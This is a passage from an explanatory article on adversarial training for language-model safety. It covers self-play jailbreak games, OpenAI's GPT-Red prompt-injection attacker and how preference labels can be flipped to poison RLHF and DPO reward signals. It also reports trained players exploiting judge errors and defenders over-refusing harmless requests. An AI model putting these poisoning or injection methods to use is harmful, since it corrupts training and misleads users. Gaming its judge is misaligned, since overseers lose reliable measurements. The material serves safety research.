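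An opponent's deviations from its learning algorithm do less damage than false rewards. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) considers players who are supposed to follow a given algorithm but sometimes deviate. In a zero-sum matrix game, each player's regret is at most about a logarithmic term, plus the total of its own deviations, plus the square root of the opponent's total. If the opponent's deviations total 10,000, they add about 100 to the player's regret, ignoring constants, whereas false rewards with C = 10,000 can add at least 5,000. Deviations change the payoffs the other player really receives, so that player is right to learn from those payoffs.

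### Beyond small tables

Most of these guarantees are weaker, or don't exist, when there are too many states to list. The table compares results for finitely many states and actions with results for linear MDPs or linear Markov games. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Finitely many states and actions | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards that change, fixed transitions | √T | √T with an impractically slow algorithm, T^(3/4) with an efficient one |
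| Corrupted rewards and transitions | √T + C | √T + C with an impractically slow algorithm, √((1 + C)T) with an efficient one |
| Any opponent, compared with the minimax value | √T if the learner sees the opponent's actions, T^(2/3) if not | √T if the learner sees the opponent's actions |
| Smallest-change poisoning | Banihashem and colleagues' defence | No version of that defence |

The first linear entry, from *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), is for learners without a simulator. Other algorithms are efficient and achieve a √T bound, but they need extra assumptions. In the second row, the efficient algorithm has a much weaker bound, about 100,000 instead of 11,000 for a million episodes and C = 10,000.

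More flexible models need their own assumptions. *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* (2024) studies MDPs whose transitions have a simple hidden structure. It achieves regret of order T^(2/3) when the losses are linear, but proves that regret must grow with the number of states unless the rewards have some structure. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) covers learners that fit a model of the environment, and achieves regret of order √T + C when an attacker corrupts the transitions. Its algorithm gives less weight to data from situations where the model is still uncertain.

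A learner trained on stored data can have a certificate instead of a regret bound. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a minimum average return that the trained policy should achieve despite any attack of a given size. In one test, the average return was 79.7 when 10% of the recorded trajectories had random rewards, and the certified minimum was 48.8. At 20%, the average was still 75.9, but the certified minimum fell to 23.2. Random rewards are a crude attack, so a better one might push the return closer to the certified minimum.

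## How do the two kinds of adversary appear in the training of language models?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round this training. A related attack, prompt injection, plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. In both cases the adversary controls some of the text the model reads, but not the rewards it learns from. Developers can therefore train a second model to play the adversary, much as Pinto and colleagues trained an opponent to push a robot. An outside attacker can instead corrupt the rewards during training by falsifying the human judgements that supply them.

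### One prompt and one reply

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat a jailbreak attempt as a zero-sum game. An attacker model writes a prompt x and a defender model writes a reply y. A third model, the judge, gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it:

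min over π_A of max over π_D of E[r(x, y)]

Here π_A and π_D are the two models' policies. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a bare refusal scores 0.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. If its reply to some prompt scored −1, an attacker could send that prompt every time, and the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the policies would not be in equilibrium.

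In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that if the defender's replies are random, this argument covers only the average score. Suppose the attacker can keep the defender's score at 0 by sending prompts that are best refused. The defender might respond to another prompt, which the attacker never sends, with an excellent reply scoring 1 three quarters of the time and an unsafe reply scoring −1 otherwise. The average score for that prompt is 0.5, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the policies are still in equilibrium.

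Wen and colleagues therefore use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give only the highest-scoring replies available for every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Since a refusal scores at least 0, none of these replies can be unsafe.

Both theorems assume that there is always a fallback that the judge scores at 0 or more, which is all "safe" means here. A defender that refuses everything also meets this standard, so the theorems don't guarantee a useful model.

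The theorems also don't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that theirs doesn't guarantee convergence. Wen and colleagues consider finding an exact equilibrium intractable for language models, so they train the two players in turn, which can cycle without converging. A defender also learns only from the prompts it encounters, whereas the theorems cover every possible prompt.

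### Shared or separate models, and whose loss is whose gain

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one network plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request, and the attacker rewrites some of these requests to disguise whether they are harmful. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the original intent, so the full rewards aren't exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat the bonus as an approximate way to restrict which policies the attacker may use.

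Wen and colleagues use two networks because training a shared network toward opposite goals can produce conflicting updates. They first train the attacker on worked examples, since an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also separate the attacker from the defender, and argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

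Both players in AdvGame pay a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which helps to keep their text readable. The defender maximises

E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where R is its reward, π_ref is the reference model's policy and β sets the size of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every text separately. A neural network can't do this. Their argument also lets the defender's best reply depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, neither of which a deployed model would see.

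Even at that equilibrium, unsafe replies would be possible, because the best policy makes a reply's probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(R/β), which a low reward reduces but does not make zero. With β = 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues use, lowering a reply's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others.

### How much more robust are the defenders?

All three papers tested the model Qwen2.5-7B against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising a jailbreak after seeing the target's replies. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

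| Test by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5 | 18.5 | – | – |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 31.9 | – | 25.3 |

Every method helped, but none came close to the safe reply to every prompt that the theorems guarantee. Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate by 39% in its developers' own test, but by only 17% and 28% in the other two tests. AdvGame has the best result, though nobody has compared it directly with MAGIC.

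The defenders were weaker against attacks unlike those they had practised on. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language. GCG instead uses the target network's gradients to build strings that are often unreadable, and it succeeded against AdvGame's defender 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam's. Wen and colleagues tried ten strategies for each harmful request, each planned over several turns of conversation. At least one worked for 85% of requests, down from 95% before training.

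A defender can also become safer by refusing too much. AdvGame training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless requests phrased to look suspicious from 98.8% to 69.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell much less, from 100% to 94.4%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from letting the attacker learn. All three papers compared full training with a version in which the attacker, or its set of attacks, stayed fixed. They measured success on disguised harmful requests from a collection called WildJailbreak:

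- For a 14-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues report 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with fixed attacks.
- Paulus and colleagues report 8.5% with a learning attacker and 16.6% with one that had learned only the required format.
- Wen and colleagues report 19.8% with a learning attacker and 12.7% with a frozen one.

In the last result, the defender trained against the frozen attacker was harder to attack, but it complied with only 81.2% of harmless requests on another test, compared with 94.5% for the full method. It was also worse at following ordinary instructions. A learning attacker may therefore improve the balance between safety and usefulness without always making the defender harder to attack.

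A learning defender also changes what the attacker learns. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used this kind of game on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model trained mainly to find prompt injections. Each round of training has seven steps:

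1. Pick a task, a starting set of files and one of several defender models.
2. Choose where the attacker may write, such as one search result or an unprotected file, and give it a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them. Discard these trial runs.
4. Check that the final attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
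5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Reward the attacker for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting and completing its task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The rewards are typically not zero-sum. If the defender ignores the planted instruction but fails at its own task, the attacker has failed and the defender hasn't fully succeeded. They are often symmetric in simpler tasks, where the attacker writes directly to the defender and tries to make it break one of its developer's rules.

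In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by using many defenders with different strengths, for much the same reason that AlphaStar trained against a league. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses.

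GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues say this makes it the largest published safety training run of its kind.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. Some of this lead comes from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, roughly matched the humans when it couldn't test drafts and did much better when it could. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both could test drafts. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI agent running a real vending machine to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

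OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of these attacks by how often they had succeeded against a defender, trained the model on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each held-out class, and 89% in the best case.

GPT-5.6 did better in other tests. GPT-Red's attacks on it in the contest scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. Once the researchers had corrected one grading error, none of the human contestants' original attacks counted as successful. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one class of direct attack that GPT-Red discovered, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded overall, and that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities didn't suffer.

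These results show a large improvement against GPT-Red and the older human attacks, but not how GPT-5.6 would fare against an attacker newly trained to beat it. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and the contest test used it without further training. KataGo's defences held up against the original adversary but not against newly trained ones. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved, and OpenAI continues to use human testers, monitoring and other safeguards.

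### Flipping people's preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two replies they prefer. A reward model learns from these choices to give preferred replies higher scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

An outside attacker can corrupt a reward model's scores by flipping some of the preference labels used to train it, without touching the language model or its prompts. Reward models usually set the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B to σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If 80 out of 100 people prefer A, the best fit is d = log(80/20), or about 1.39. Flipping 30 of those 80 labels makes the scores equal, and flipping one more puts B ahead, so the language model learns to prefer B.

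*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows how to choose which labels to flip when many comparisons affect the same policy. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. For a simple class of policies, each flip changes the slope of the training loss by an amount that does not depend on the policy's current parameters. The paper derives a similar result for reward models that are linear in their features.

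The 100 comparisons show why this helps. The slope of the loss at a score difference of d is 100σ(d) − 80, and each flip from A to B adds 1 to it. Training settles where the slope is zero. At d = 0 the slope is −30, so an attacker who wants training to settle there needs 30 flips.

With many features, the slope becomes a vector, the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target policy, and let vᵢ be the change caused by flipping label i. The attacker needs a set of flips F for which

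Σ vᵢ = −g, summing over every i in F

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general. The paper gives two approximate methods. One uses an algorithm for finding nearby lattice points and is practical only for small data sets. The other is a much faster greedy method that repeatedly flips the label whose effect lines up best with what remains of −g.

The cost depends on how far the target is from the honest policy and on how similar the flips' effects are. If no flip's effect is longer than B, and the cosine similarity between any two is at most μ in size, then K flips can't reach the target exactly when

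‖g‖² > B² [K + μK(K − 1)]

Suppose ‖g‖ is 10 and B is 1. If all the effects are at right angles to one another, μ is 0 and the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If μ is 0.1, this test rules out attacks with fewer than 28 flips, and if μ is 1, it rules out only those with fewer than 10. A data set with many similar comparisons may be easier to poison because the effects of the flips reinforce one another.

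The researchers tested the methods on real human preferences between online replies. In one test, both methods found the 7 of 50 labels they needed to flip. After retraining on the altered labels, the absolute changes in the policy's probabilities summed to 0.224. In the tests on these data, the attacked policy came within about 0.012 of the intended one. A larger test required flipping 10 of 401 labels, about 2.5%.

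We can't tell from these numbers how many label flips would make a deployed language model dangerous. The researchers first chose which labels to flip and then derived the target from them, so they knew a few flips would be enough to reach it. A target chosen for its harmfulness might need many more flips or be unreachable. In a large neural network, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so the attacker can't add up fixed amounts in this way.

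### If the judge is wrong

Self-play makes a model more robust to hostile inputs, but it doesn't protect the reward. If the judge makes mistakes, both players train on incorrect rewards.

Suppose a refusal scores 0 but the judge mistakenly gives 0.5 to one kind of dangerous reply. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender never refuses a prompt when it could give that reply, because refusing would score less. Both safety theorems still hold, since the dangerous reply counts as safe. The attacker earns reward for low scores, so it learns to avoid prompts that lead to this reply instead of exposing the mistake, and the problem gets worse as both players optimise better.

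An attacker can exploit the opposite mistake, in which a harmless reply is scored as a violation. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly did this. In one task, the defender had to avoid emojis and other symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program checking the rule counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Training on such cases could teach a defender to avoid good replies.

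A judge can also be accurate but measure only part of the desired behavior. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender, with a judge that scores replies from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's is 1 minus the attacker's. Since every training request is harmful, a defender that refuses everything earns the maximum, and the game itself doesn't reward it for continuing to answer harmless questions.

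Paulus and colleagues found that the way the judge evaluates replies affects how well the training works. Their judge normally compares two replies and picks the better one. When it scored each reply separately instead, both players' training scores looked better, though scores from different judges can't be compared directly. But attacks on a standard test succeeded 14.1% of the time instead of 4.7%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the players had learned to exploit the judge's scoring.

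Liu and colleagues argue that their improvements are real because they persist under other judges. For example, a defender trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge still looked safer when WildGuard assessed it. The defender is therefore unlikely to have merely learned Qwen3Guard's quirks, but the two judges might make some of the same mistakes.

Wen and colleagues' results give a reason to worry about this. They used Qwen3Guard both to train MAGIC and to judge most of their tests. With Qwen3Guard as judge, plain harmful requests from the HarmBench collection succeeded 25.0% of the time before training and 1.9% afterwards. A separate test, also on HarmBench requests without added attacks, used GPT-4o as judge and found rates of 25.6% and 13.4%. The judges roughly agreed about the original model but not about the trained one. Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap, with 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4%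 under GPT-4o, but its developers trained it with WildGuard, so overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't be the whole explanation. The two tests may have differed in other ways, or specialised safety judges may tend to miss the same harmful replies.

An outside attacker could cause such mistakes deliberately. Judges are often models trained on human labels, so someone who flips enough labels might make a judge approve a particular kind of harmful reply. The judge would then repeat the mistake whenever such a reply came up, without further intervention by the attacker. The total corruption would keep growing as training continued, so the regret bounds for learners facing limited corruption would soon guarantee nothing.

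AdvGame's use of comparisons wouldn't prevent this. It trains the defender by DPO on the judge's preferences, so a corrupted judge would have the same effect as flipping labels throughout training. Comparing replies helps when a judge's scores are inconsistent, but not when it reliably prefers the wrong reply.

Developers don't need a learned judge when a program can check the outcome. Some of GPT-Red's training tasks test whether the defender has revealed a secret PIN. These checks can contain errors, as the Chinese replies showed, but an attacker can't corrupt them by flipping human preferences. No simple program can decide whether a page of medical or chemical advice is harmful, so training on such replies still depends on people's judgements or on models trained on those judgements.
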